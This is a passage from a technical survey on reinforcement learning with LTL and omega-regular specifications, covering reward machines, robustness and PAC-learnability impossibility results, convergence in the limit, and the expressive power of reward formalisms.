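The new method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks, tied on a fourth, and was the slowest on the two largest. So it is not generally faster, and its advantage is that it can learn without episodes. The last column shows that the choice of penalty matters, since c = −1 was enough for most tasks but "adverse" used −150. The experimenters could check the learned policies with a model checker, but a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot.

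### Adding a second goal

Policies that satisfy a specification equally well may differ in how much energy they use or how much work they get done. Kazemi and colleagues extend the construction to a robot that must first maximise the probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification and then, among the policies that do so, maximise an ordinary average reward.

The best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose the robot must visit the charger infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays at its workplace and nothing for travelling or charging. If it works for k steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198 and less than 1 for any fixed k. If it makes each period of work longer than the last, its average reward is 1 and it still charges infinitely often.

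The reward machine approximates this with one extra bit. While the bit is 0, the robot collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the machine subtracts enough from every reward to make even the best step worse than any step with the bit at 0. The bit returns to 0 when the robot makes an accepting step. The robot can also reset the automaton or the bit, at a large penalty.

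For every ε > 0, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough, the reward-optimal positional policies maximise the satisfaction probability and come within ε of the best ordinary average. The penalty must be chosen after β. If the robot follows such a policy but lets β shrink towards 0 over time, it reaches the best average exactly.

In seven case studies with up to 28 environment states, every learned policy satisfied its specification with probability 1. On the task where the robot must alternate between work and charging, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. On the other six tasks, the best possible average was 0. Five policies came within 0.004 of it, and the sixth, for the "vessels" task, averaged −0.1.

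### What the assumption excludes

Safety specifications are the most important class that absolute liveness excludes. For example, □¬f ("never fall") is not an absolute liveness specification, because a single fall violates it permanently. Absolute liveness also excludes combinations such as "reach the charger before you fall", as well as "visit the petrol station exactly once" and tasks with a deadline.

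Kazemi and colleagues point out that one can replace any satisfiable φ with ◇φ, which is an absolute liveness specification. For safety specifications, this changes the task. "Never fall" becomes "from some time on, never fall", which allows the robot to fall any finite number of times first. This may be acceptable for a robot that learns in a padded room and only has to behave well in the end. It is not acceptable if the first fall destroys the robot, but in that case the environment is not communicating anyway.

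Safety can be hard to learn without episodes even in a communicating environment. If a mechanic repairs the robot after each fall, the two-state limit-average machine for □¬f still gives every policy the right value. But the machine must stay in its second state forever after the first fall, so the product of the environment and the machine is not communicating. A robot that learns over a single lifetime gets a reward of 0 at every step after its first fall, whatever it does, so it can learn nothing more about how to avoid falling. If the machine returned to its initial state when the mechanic arrived, the robot could go on learning, but the rewards would no longer express "never fall".

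## Does expressing a specification in rewards make it learnable?

The two-state limit-average machine for □¬f gives every policy a value equal to its satisfaction probability, so the rewards express the specification exactly. But no learning algorithm is guaranteed to find a good policy for □¬f within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. The difficulty comes from the specification itself. Its satisfaction probability can jump when a transition probability changes by a tiny amount, so a policy's value must also jump under any rewards that express the specification exactly.

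### A small change in the probabilities

Alur and colleagues show how large the jump can be with an environment that offers one choice. Suppose a robot stands on a ledge and has to satisfy □¬f, "never fall":

- *Hold* keeps it on the ledge with probability p₁. Otherwise it falls.
- *Jump* makes it fall with probability p₂. Otherwise it lands on firm ground, where it is safe forever.

If p₁ = p₂ = 1, holding forever is safe and jumping always fails. If both probabilities drop to 1 − δ, a robot that holds forever eventually falls with probability 1, while a robot that jumps at once survives with probability δ. Jumping at once is therefore optimal for every δ above 0. In the original environment, however, jumping at once satisfies the specification with probability 0, while the best policy, holding forever, satisfies it with probability 1.

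The table compares satisfaction probabilities with the discounted value of a reward of −1 for the first fall, with γ = 0.99.

| δ | Hold forever, satisfaction | Jump, satisfaction | Hold forever, discounted | Jump, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 | −0.0001 | −0.999999 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | −0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.50 | −0.99 |

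The discounted values change gradually, and holding stays optimal in every row. Many designers would prefer the robot to hold, because with δ = 0.000001 it stays up for a million steps on average if it holds and almost certainly falls immediately if it jumps. That preference does not quite match the specification "never fall".

A specification is *robust* if, for every MDP and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, when the transition probabilities change by at most δ, an optimal policy for the changed MDP is still within ε of optimal in the original. Discounted rewards are robust. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the MDP has n states, changing each transition probability by at most δ changes a positional policy's value by at most nδ / (2(1 − γ)²). Safety is not robust, as Littman and colleagues found in 2017. The limit average is not robust either, because the two-state safety machine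 reproduces the second and third columns of the table exactly.

A learner that counts the transitions it observes would not make the mistake in this example, because it never observes an impossible transition and so never gives the jump a chance of survival that it does not have. It could make the opposite mistake and miss a transition that exists, but a robot that holds when it should have jumped loses only δ. Proving that learning is impossible therefore requires a different environment. The ledge example still rules out a class of reductions.

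### Reducing safety to a robust reward

As in Open Problem 2, the designer may change the environment as well as the rewards, but each step of the new environment may use at most one step of the old one. Alur and colleagues call such a reduction robust if, for every task and every ε > 0, there is some ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of optimal in the new task corresponds to a policy within ε of optimal in the old one. Robustness matters because a learner in practice finds only nearly optimal policies.

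They prove that no robust reduction of this kind turns safety into discounted rewards, or into any other robust specification that always has an optimal policy. Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that such a reduction exists and applies it to the ledge.

1. The reduction does not see the transition probabilities. It therefore returns the same new states, actions and rewards for δ = 0 as for any other δ. The new transition probabilities are mixtures of the old ones with fixed weights, so they too change by at most δ.
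2. Take ε = 1/2. The reduction supplies an ε′ for the new environment with δ = 0. Because the new specification is robust, some small δ > 0 has the property that every optimal policy of the new environment with this δ is within ε′ of optimal in the one with δ = 0.
3. Take such a policy and translate it back. By step 2, it satisfies □¬f with probability at least 1/2 on the ledge with δ = 0.
4. A robust reduction also preserves exact optimality, so the same translated policy is optimal on the ledge with the small δ. It therefore jumps at once, and with δ = 0 it satisfies □¬f with probability 0. This contradicts step 3.

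The limit-average machine that Le and colleagues built for ω-regular objectives gives a robust reduction, since a policy within ε of the best average is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This does not contradict the theorem, because limit-average rewards are not themselves robust. Rewards that are faithful to □¬f cannot also vary smoothly with the environment.

The proof still works if each simulated step may take a bounded number of real steps. Alur and colleagues therefore ask, as Open Problem 3, whether a robust reduction from LTL to discounted rewards exists when that number may be unbounded. Le and colleagues claim answers to Open Problems 1 and 4 but do not address Open Problem 3.

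The answer depends on whether a simulated step has to end. If it must end with probability 1 for every transition function, the answer is no. The probability that the step is still unfinished after k real steps depends continuously on the transition probabilities and decreases to 0 as k grows. The transition functions on fixed finite sets of states and actions form a closed and bounded set, so by Dini's theorem this decrease is uniform. The new transition probabilities therefore depend continuously on the old ones, which is all the four-step proof requires.

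Safety has a robust reduction if a simulated step may go on forever. The new environment has one action for each deterministic positional policy. Taking an action means following its policy until the robot falls, which earns −1. A step that never ends earns 0, so the value of each action is minus the probability of a fall. The reduction is useless, though, because a learner whose first choice is a perfectly safe policy waits forever for that step to finish.

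### No sample bound for safety

The usual standard for a learning algorithm is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, the learner takes one step or resets the environment in each round, then outputs its current best policy. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of the policies the learner ever outputs may be more than ε below the optimum. The bound N can depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the specification, ε and δ, but not on the transition probabilities.

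Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, and N can be polynomial. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has this guarantee for safety specifications, however fast N is allowed to grow.

In their environment, a robot is in a hall and can stay there or move permanently to a cellar. One of the two rooms has a trap that catches the robot with probability δ at each step, but both look safe. The robot should stay in the hall forever if the trap is in the cellar, and leave at once if the trap is in the hall. Each of these policies succeeds with probability 1 in its own case.

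For ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of optimal in both cases. If a policy is within ε of optimal when the trap is in the cellar, then with probability at least 1 − ε it keeps the agent in the hall for as long as nothing happens. When the trap is in the hall, an agent following this policy is caught with probability at least 1 − ε, so the policy is more than ε below the optimum.

Suppose an algorithm has a guarantee N for some such ε and a failure probability of 0.1. Choose δ so small that the trap stays hidden throughout the first 2N + 1 rounds with probability at least 0.9. For N = 1,000,000, δ = 0.00000005 is small enough. While the trap stays hidden, the learner's observations are the same as in a building without a trap. So in a building without a trap, with probability at least 0.8, at most N of the first 2N + 1 policies are bad for a trap in the cellar. By the same argument, with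 probability at least 0.8, at most N are bad for a trap in the hall. These two events cannot happen together, because at least one of the 2N + 1 policies would then be good in both cases, and no policy is. Two events that exclude each other cannot both have probability 0.8, so no algorithm has such a guarantee.

At ten decisions a second, those two million rounds last about 56 hours, while the trap takes 23 days on average to catch a robot standing on it. Discounting would hide this problem, unlike the limit average, because such a slow trap hardly affects the discounted total. Since the two-state machine expresses safety, there is no PAC algorithm for limit-average rewards either, and Alur and colleagues note that a modified proof covers reachability.

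In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin independently found exactly which LTL formulas are PAC-learnable. According to Alur and colleagues, a PAC algorithm exists if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that there is a horizon H such that the first H labels of any sequence determine whether it satisfies the formula. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" is finitary, but ◇b, □¬f, □◇b, ◇□b and "visit the petrol station exactly once" are not.

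If the first H labels decide the outcome, an error of at most δ in each transition probability changes a policy's chance of success by at most nHδ, where n is the number of states. The learner can therefore calculate from n, H and ε how accurate its estimates must be. Without a horizon, it can't calculate this, because a transition too rare to appear in the data can still decide the outcome.

Finitary specifications are also the ones that a step-counting machine expresses under discounting. For any other specification, running a PAC algorithm with a discount factor γ close to 1 guarantees a good solution only to the discounted problem.

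### Learning in the limit

A weaker requirement is that the learner's policies eventually become good, with no guarantee of how long this takes. An algorithm *converges in the limit* if, with probability 1, the values of its successive policies tend to the best achievable value. Q-learning does this for discounted rewards. In their Open Problem 4, Alur and colleagues ask whether some algorithm does this for all LTL specifications, and Le and colleagues answer yes.

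They first give an algorithm for limit-average rewards that uses a discounted PAC learner as a subroutine. In round k = 1, 2, 3, …, it asks the subroutine for a positional policy with

- discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k,
- an error of at most 1/k in the discounted total,
- a failure probability of at most 1/k².

The idea comes from Blackwell optimality. When γ is above the Blackwell discount factor, every discount-optimal policy also has the best limit average. The learner isn't given this threshold, but 1 − 1/k eventually exceeds it as k grows. The argument is still incomplete because the subroutine returns only approximately optimal policies, and such a policy could have a worse limit average.

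Le and colleagues close this gap by using the fact that there are only finitely many deterministic positional policies. Let Δ be the difference between the best limit average and the next best. For each policy, (1 − γ) times the discounted value tends to the limit average as γ approaches 1. Once γ is close enough to 1, the two values are within Δ/4 of each other for every policy. Using the scaled discounted values to compare the returned policy with the best one therefore introduces an error of at most Δ/4 for each policy, and the subroutine's own error soon adds less than another Δ/4. The returned policy's limit average is then at most 3Δ/4 below the best. (The published proof has 4Δ/3, which would not be enough.) Every suboptimal policy is at least Δ below the best, so the returned policy is exactly optimal.

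The subroutine's failure probabilities in successive rounds are 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on, which add up to about 1.64. Because this sum is finite, only finitely many rounds fail, with probability 1. Therefore, from some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is exactly optimal.

For an ω-regular specification, the learner runs this algorithm on the product of the environment and the limit-average machine. This product is usually not communicating, but earlier convergence proofs for average rewards assumed a communicating environment or a similar structure. Le and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first proof without such an assumption.

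### Why the learner cannot tell when to stop

The guarantee does not cover how many rounds are needed, as the fast and slow routes to the goal show. In this example, the two-state reachability machine is used, p = 0.8 for the fast route, and the discount factor in round k is 1 − 1/k. An exact solver then prefers the slow route only when k > 4/q + 1, where q is the slow route's chance of arriving at each further step. The switch comes at about round 400 for q = 0.01, round 40,000 for q = 0.0001 and round 4 million for q = 0.000001.

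If q is 0, the fast route is the right answer in every round. A learner that has returned the fast route a thousand times in a row may therefore have been right every time, or it may be wrong and need another 39,000 rounds to reach the right answer. Le and colleagues say they cannot give a finite-time guarantee, and the impossibility theorem shows that nobody can without further assumptions.

Later rounds also need many more samples. In the worst case, solving a discounted problem takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for each state-action pair, even if the learner can sample any action in any state at will. In round k, where γ = 1 − 1/k and ε = 1/k, that is about k⁵ samples per pair, or roughly 10²³ in round 40,000, before counting the extra states that the reward machine adds. Le and colleagues point out that reusing estimates from earlier rounds would help in practice, but the algorithm is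 best read as an existence proof.

A learner can converge in the limit without rewards. It can repeatedly return to the start, try random actions for longer and longer episodes, and count the outcomes. With probability 1, it has seen every reachable transition after some finite time, and its estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. Once the estimated support is correct, the estimated satisfaction probability of every positional policy on the product of the environment and the automaton converges to the true one. There are finitely many such policies, so from some time on, the policy with the highest estimate is the best. This learner also doesn't detect when it has reached that point. Translating the specification into rewards lets designers use current and future algorithms for average rewards.

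### What a known recurrence time buys

To determine when to stop, the learner needs more prior information about the transition probabilities than which ones are nonzero. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and each press does nothing with probability 1 − 3δ. One button takes the robot to its charger with probability 2δ and wrecks it with probability δ, and the other swaps these two probabilities. Even if the learner is given all the possible outcomes, it cannot tell the buttons apart until a press has an effect, which takes 1/(3δ) presses on average.

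In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) assume instead that the learner knows how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour. Under a positional policy, a run eventually stays within a set of states and keeps visiting all of them. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps in which the run visits every state of one such set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all positional policies.

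Knowing T rules out the small positive probabilities that cause the trouble. With ε = 0.05, a recurrence time of at most 1,000 means that q on the slow route is either 0 or at least about 0.003. A robot that has repeatedly waited a thousand steps without reaching the goal can then conclude that the slow route doesn't lead there.

The ω-PAC algorithm builds a model of the product of the environment and the automaton. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has k samples of it. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where success is certain. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps from the start and updates the counts. This makes the robot explore, because a policy that relies on unknown pairs has a high estimated chance of success until the robot has tried those pairs k times. The algorithm stops when the robot can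 reach only known pairs within T steps.

For a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the failure probability the user chooses. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm follows policies more than 9ε below the optimum for at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps during learning, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the state set of the product. The algorithm does not need the support as input.

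Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the robot must visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. The program ran for about 40 minutes. The bound is probably far too cautious, since they never saw a run end with a suboptimal policy, and much smaller values of k usually sufficed in a second test on a chain of eight states.

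A designer is more likely to know the smallest non-zero transition probability than the recurrence time T. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T based on this probability and the number of states, but the bound is exponential in the number of states. For the grid, which has 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the bound is about 20 billion, a billion times the true value of T.

### The price of recurrence

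Wagner and colleagues obtain much sharper bounds for a narrower class of tasks and a more powerful learner. Their learner has a *generative model*, so it can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state. This assumption suits a simulator better than a real robot. The task is constrained recurrence. For example, the robot might have to maximize its probability of returning to the lab again and again, while keeping the probability that it does the same for its charger at 0.9 or higher.

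The bound depends on two properties of the environment, B and p. B is the longest expected time, over all deterministic positional policies and starting states, before a run reaches states it will keep returning to. p is the smallest non-zero probability of a transition inside a maximal end component, which is an end component not contained in a larger one.

The algorithm takes the same number of samples of every state-action pair and proceeds in three steps:

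1. It uses the transitions it has seen to find the maximal end components.
2. It shrinks each of these components to a single state, with an extra action for staying in the component forever. Whether staying satisfies each recurrence property depends only on which states the component contains. The task is now to reach the right components.
3. It expresses this reachability task in average rewards and solves it with the algorithm of Wei et al. (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*.

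The first step fails if an important transition never appears in the samples. A transition inside a component has probability at least p, so about 1/p samples reveal it. A transition that leads out of a would-be component can be rarer than p, but then a robot that keeps using the action that causes it takes a long time to leave, which makes B large. So about B samples are enough to reveal some way out. With N samples per state-action pair, the chance of a wrong result is at most |S|²|A|e^(−Np) + |S||A|e^(−N/B). For ten states, three actions, p = 0.001 and B = 100, about 8,700 samples per pair are enough to find the right components with probability at least 0.95.

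In total, the algorithm needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair. Wagner and colleagues compare this with the number needed for other objectives. In each row of the table, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

| Objective | Samples per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Limit-average reward | (H + B) / ε² |
| Reachability | B / ε² |
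| Recurrence | 1/p + B/ε² |

H measures how much the starting state can affect the rewards collected before the average reward settles to its long-run value. Only the first row has no quantities that depend on the transition probabilities, which is consistent with the theorem that PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards but not for the other three objectives.

The term 1/p appears only for recurrence, and Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it. Their example is again a choice between a gamble, which satisfies the recurrence property with probability 1/2, and a patrol. The patrol takes the robot to a waiting room, from which it visits a charger with probability β at each step and then returns. The patrol succeeds with certainty if β is above 0 and never succeeds otherwise. To come within 1/8 of the optimum in both cases, the learner has to determine whether β is 0,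 which takes about 1/p samples when the only prior information is that β is either 0 or at least p.

The difference between a tiny β and β = 0 does not show up in B, because the patrolling robot takes at most two steps to reach states it will keep returning to, whatever β is. An average reward for each visit to the charger would barely change either, since a patrol with a tiny β receives almost the same reward as one with β = 0. This continuity is why limit-average rewards cannot express recurrence through labels alone, but it also makes such a reward easier to learn.

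If the designer knows neither B nor p, the learner can run the algorithm on more and more samples, raising its guess for B and lowering ε as it goes. After N samples per pair, Wagner and colleagues set the guess for B to N^(1/4) and ε to N^(−1/4). With probability 1, both the shortfall from the optimum and any violation of the constraint then tend to 0, but again there is no bound on how long this takes. They leave the extension from recurrence to all ω-regular objectives for future work.

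### Regret over a single lifetime

All these guarantees concern the policy that the learner outputs. For a robot that learns on the job, performance during learning also matters. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost after t steps compared with an optimal policy. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove regret bounds for average rewards with constraints. They assume that the environment is weakly communicating, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it eventually leaves forever under every policy.

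In a communicating environment, a reward of 1 for each b expresses □◇b, so regret bounds for average rewards apply to this specification. If the best average g is positive and the regret grows more slowly than the number of steps t, the number of b's the robot has seen must keep growing, so the robot satisfies □◇b during its single learning run. But the bound may guarantee nothing for a long time. If the charger is on a loop of 3,000 steps, g is 1/3,000, and a regret bound of 100√t doesn't guarantee even one visit within the first 90 billion steps.

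## How do the formalisms compare when every policy must be ranked correctly?

An optimality-preserving translation only has to get the best policies right and may rank the others in any order. For example, the limit-average machine for ω-regular objectives can give an average of 0 both to a robot that charges forever but departs from the listed actions and to a robot that never charges. The order of the other policies matters because learning algorithms often stop at a suboptimal policy, and the rewards then determine which of these policies rank higher.

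Under a stricter test, a policy with a higher satisfaction probability must have a higher value, and policies with equal satisfaction probabilities must have equal values. The two-state limit-average machines for reachability and safety pass this test because each policy's value equals its satisfaction probability.

### Orderings in a known environment

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy orderings they can produce. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can. The four most relevant here are discounted rewards without memory, discounted reward machines, limit-average rewards without memory, and LTL, which ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy a formula.

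The policies they rank may be randomised but are positional, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce positional policies. The designer knows the whole environment, including the transition probabilities, before choosing the rewards. That knowledge would make the weaker test trivial for positional policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that an ordinary reward function can make any deterministic positional policy optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes.

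### Three orderings that separate the formalisms

Suppose a robot is in a room with a door that locks behind it, and at each step it leaves with probability α. The specification is "never leave". If α is 0, the robot never leaves. If α is above 0, however small, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1. The correct ordering therefore ranks the policy with α = 0 first and all other policies tied below it.

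A limit-average reward of 1 per step in the room gives exactly these values, 1 and 0. This reward needs no memory because the robot's location shows whether it has left. The table compares this with the discounted sum of the same rewards for γ = 0.99.

| Probability of leaving at each step | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit average | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
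| Discounted sum | 100 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 1 |

No discounted reward machine can produce the correct ordering. A tiny change in α hardly affects the early part of the run, and later rewards have almost no weight, so the value changes continuously with α. If all policies with α above 0 have the same value, the policy with α = 0 must have that value too.

The impossibility proof for reachability used the same continuity, but the jump there came from a transition probability the designer did not know. Here the environment is deterministic and fully known, and the jump comes from the robot's own random choices. The discounted rewards in the table still pass the weaker test because never leaving is the only optimal policy. They fail the stricter test because a robot that stays for 10,000 steps on average scores far better than one that leaves at once.

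LTL cannot express the second ordering. A robot stays in one place and can take action A, B or C at each step. The designer wants "always A" to rank above "always B", and "always B" above "always C". Rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C produce this ranking under both discounting and the limit average. Each of the three policies produces a single run, and an LTL formula is either true or false on that run, so at least two of the policies must tie. The same argument applies to every ω-regular objective.

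The example shows that translating rewards into specifications is impossible when the whole ordering of policies must be preserved. The LTL formula "always A" still identifies the best policy, but it ranks the other two equally. This is consistent with the earlier sections, which translate specifications into rewards.

The third ordering resembles the earlier example of the checkpoint and the depot, and it ranks the route through the checkpoint first. The LTL formula "eventually the checkpoint" gives this ordering, and so does a discounted reward of 1 for entering the checkpoint. A limit-average reward without memory again gives both routes the same value.

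The reachability machine avoids this failure because it has one bit of memory, which Subramani and colleagues do not allow for limit averages. Discounting works here, despite the theorem that rules it out for ◇b, because both routes take a known, fixed time.

| Correct ordering | Discounted, no memory | Discounted reward machine | Limit average, no memory | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving first, all others level | no | no | yes | yes |
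| Always A, then always B, then always C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Checkpoint route above direct route | yes | yes | no | yes |

These failures remain if policies may depend on history, because the larger set of policies still includes the positional ones, which the rewards cannot rank correctly.

Some policy orderings cannot be expressed even by assigning an arbitrary score to each complete run. Suppose the robot must stay safe with probability at least 0.9, and all policies that meet this threshold rank equally, as do all that miss it. If the robot chooses a safe room with probability θ and an unsafe one otherwise, its expected score is a linear function of θ, so it cannot be constant below 0.9, jump at 0.9 and be constant again above it. Subramani and colleagues express such thresholds by applying a function to the expected total.

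### Limit averages with memory

Limit-average reward machines, which are not among the 17 formalisms, can rank positional policies in the same order as any ω-regular objective, even if the designer does not know the transition probabilities. One such machine runs a deterministic Rabin automaton for the objective and records every transition (s, a, s′) that has occurred. At each step, it computes the set of pairs of environment state and automaton state reachable from the current pair through recorded transitions alone. It gives a reward of 1 if this set contains a state from Aᵢ and none from Rᵢ for some Rabin pair, and 0 otherwise.

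A robot with a positional policy chooses in the same way every time it returns to a state, so any transition it has made once can happen again. With probability 1, the run eventually stays within a set of pairs and visits each of them infinitely often. The machine eventually records every possible transition between these pairs, and the set it computes is then exactly this set. From then on, every reward is 1 if the run satisfies the objective and 0 if it does not, so the value of every positional policy equals its probability of satisfying the objective.

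If policies may depend on history, no finite machine can rank every policy correctly for □◇b. This is true even in a known environment with one state, where the robot can charge or idle at each step. By the earlier argument about rare b's, a robot that idles for long enough between charges earns almost as little as one that never charges, although it should rank equally with one that always charges.

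The translation by Le and colleagues covers history-dependent policies because it only has to ensure that every policy with the highest average reward satisfies the specification. In this environment, that means every such policy must charge infinitely often.

### Tasks that are not specifications

A designer may also want to judge policies directly, without first specifying which runs are acceptable. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of finite runs. They consider deterministic positional policies and discounted rewards without memory, in an environment the designer knows. For each kind, they find tasks that no such reward function expresses.

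In one example, a robot moves between two rooms. It has two actions, A and B, and both take it to the other room. The acceptable policies use A in one room and B in the other. Without memory, a policy's value is the sum of a contribution from its action in the first room, x, and one from its action in the second, y. The two acceptable policies have the values

x(A) + y(B) and x(B) + y(A),

while the unacceptable ones have the values

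x(A) + y(A) and x(B) + y(B).

Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones.

Subramani and colleagues solve the problem with one bit of memory, using a reward machine that stores the last action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. Acceptable policies then earn γ/(1 − γ) and unacceptable ones earn 0. Without memory, a limit-average reward fails for the same reason as a discounted one, because it also adds a separate contribution for each room.

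Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds suitable rewards if they exist and otherwise reports that there are none. Given a set of acceptable policies, it first computes how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is then a linear function of the unknown rewards, so the algorithm can use a linear program to search for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than every policy outside the set that differs from one of them in a single state.

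Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable rewards. The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, but it can handle a finite list of environments at once. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each environment on such a list even though no single reward function works for all of them.

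Skalse and Abate describe *modal* tasks, which concern what a robot could do as well as what it does, such as the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can go down to a cellar, whose door opens from the inside in one building but not in another. Under one policy, the robot waits in the hall forever. Under a second, it goes to the cellar and waits there without ever trying the door. Both policies follow the instruction in the first building, so they should be ranked equally there. In the second building, only the policy of waiting in the hall follows it.

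Each robot produces the same run in both buildings. Any method that scores runs therefore ranks the two robots the same way in both buildings, no matter how much memory it uses or how it aggregates the rewards. LTL has the same limitation because, as Skalse and Abate note, its formulas concern only what actually happens. The weaker test is easy to pass here, since a reward of 1 for each step in the hall makes waiting there optimal in both buildings.

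Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for discounted rewards without memory. For any modal task and any known transition function, some reward function orders policies correctly, but no single reward function does so for every transition function unless the ordering could have come from a fixed reward function. To write the rewards for a known building, the designer would have to list every room from which the robot can get back to the hall.

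### Are reward machines equivalent to regular expressions?

According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, reward machines have the same expressive power as regular expressions and cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. A regular expression describes a set of finite sequences, such as all those that end in b. Finite automata recognise exactly the sets that regular expressions describe.

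For individual rewards, reward machines are as expressive as finite automata. The histories after which a reward machine gives a particular reward always form a regular set, and for every regular set, some machine gives a reward of 1 exactly when the history so far belongs to it. Varricchione and colleagues rely on this correspondence when they write that a reward machine can encode any behaviour in a regular language. Donnelly and colleagues use it to explain why ordinary reward machines cannot count without limit.

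The claim also holds for tasks that end. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a reward machine runs until it enters a terminal state. One machine gives a reward of 1 and stops once the agent has reached, in order, a red triangle, a green object, and a blue object that is not a triangle. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability that the agent ever completes the sequence. No finite history determines whether □◇b holds, so a task of this kind cannot express □◇b.

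For runs that never end, the claim overstates what reward machines can express under discounting. "Any labels, then b" is a regular expression, but no discounted reward machine expresses ◇b for all transition functions. Under the limit average, the claim understates what reward machines can express, as the two-state machine for □¬f shows. A later chapter of the thesis mentions the result by Le and colleagues and adds that the classic reinforcement learning setting uses discounted rewards instead.

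### Combining a specification with rewards

An ω-regular objective only separates success from failure, so it cannot rank one success above another. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must bring mail and coffee to an office. It may collect them in either order, but getting the mail first is better because the coffee stays hot. If the specification requires the mail first, a robot that has to get the coffee first fails completely, even if it delivers both.

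Rewards can express this preference, but they may also lead the robot to take a risk the designer would not accept. In another example from the same paper, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office building, and a loose electrical wire blocks one of the corridors between them. The robot can take the long way round or try to repair the wire, but attempting the repair disables the robot with probability 1/5.

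If all corridors are equally long, a round takes six corridors by the safe route and four after a successful repair. With a reward of 1 per round, the safe robot earns 1/6, or about 0.17, per corridor, while the robot that attempts the repair earns an expected 0.8/4 = 0.2. Discounting also favours the repair, although only the safe robot is certain to keep patrolling.

An *ω-regular reward machine* is a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. The robot must first maximise the probability of making infinitely many accepting transitions, then maximise the discounted reward among the policies that do so. In the patrol example, the designer marks the completion of a round as accepting, which makes the safe route optimal. If every transition is accepting, only the rewards matter, so these machines can express everything that discounted reward machines can. They can also express everything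 that Büchi automata can, because only the specification matters when every reward is 0.

This two-level objective may have no best policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step of charging, and must charge infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that works for 1,000 steps and then charges forever earns about 99.996. Working longer before charging brings the total closer to 100, but no policy that ever charges reaches it. Hahn and colleagues therefore look for policies that maximise the satisfaction probability and come within ε of the best possible reward.

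No single number per policy can reproduce the two-level ordering in general. Suppose a robot collects a parcel worth 1 with probability r, then goes to its charger for good with probability p. Policies with a higher p rank higher, and r decides between policies with the same p. The numbers assigned to policies with the same p must therefore span an interval, from r = 0 to r = 1, and the intervals for different values of p cannot overlap. This is impossible because p can take uncountably many values, while the number line contains only countably many non-overlapping intervals of positive length. Subramani and colleagues likewise note that no real-valued function on policies can represent some orderings of this kind.

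Near-optimal policies are easier to obtain. Hahn and colleagues turn the two-level objective into an ordinary sum of rewards by dividing each run into two phases. In the first phase, the robot collects its usual rewards, and after each step it moves to the second phase with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor. This random switch has the same effect as discounting. (The published definition exchanges λ and 1 − λ, but the caption of the accompanying figure has them the right way round.)

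The second phase uses the random ending from the earlier translation for Büchi conditions, with ζ in place of λ and a reward f when the run ends. If ζ is close enough to 1, the expected total is close to the discounted reward plus f times the satisfaction probability. In the original environment, the robot follows its first-phase policy until later rewards are negligible, then switches to its second-phase policy.

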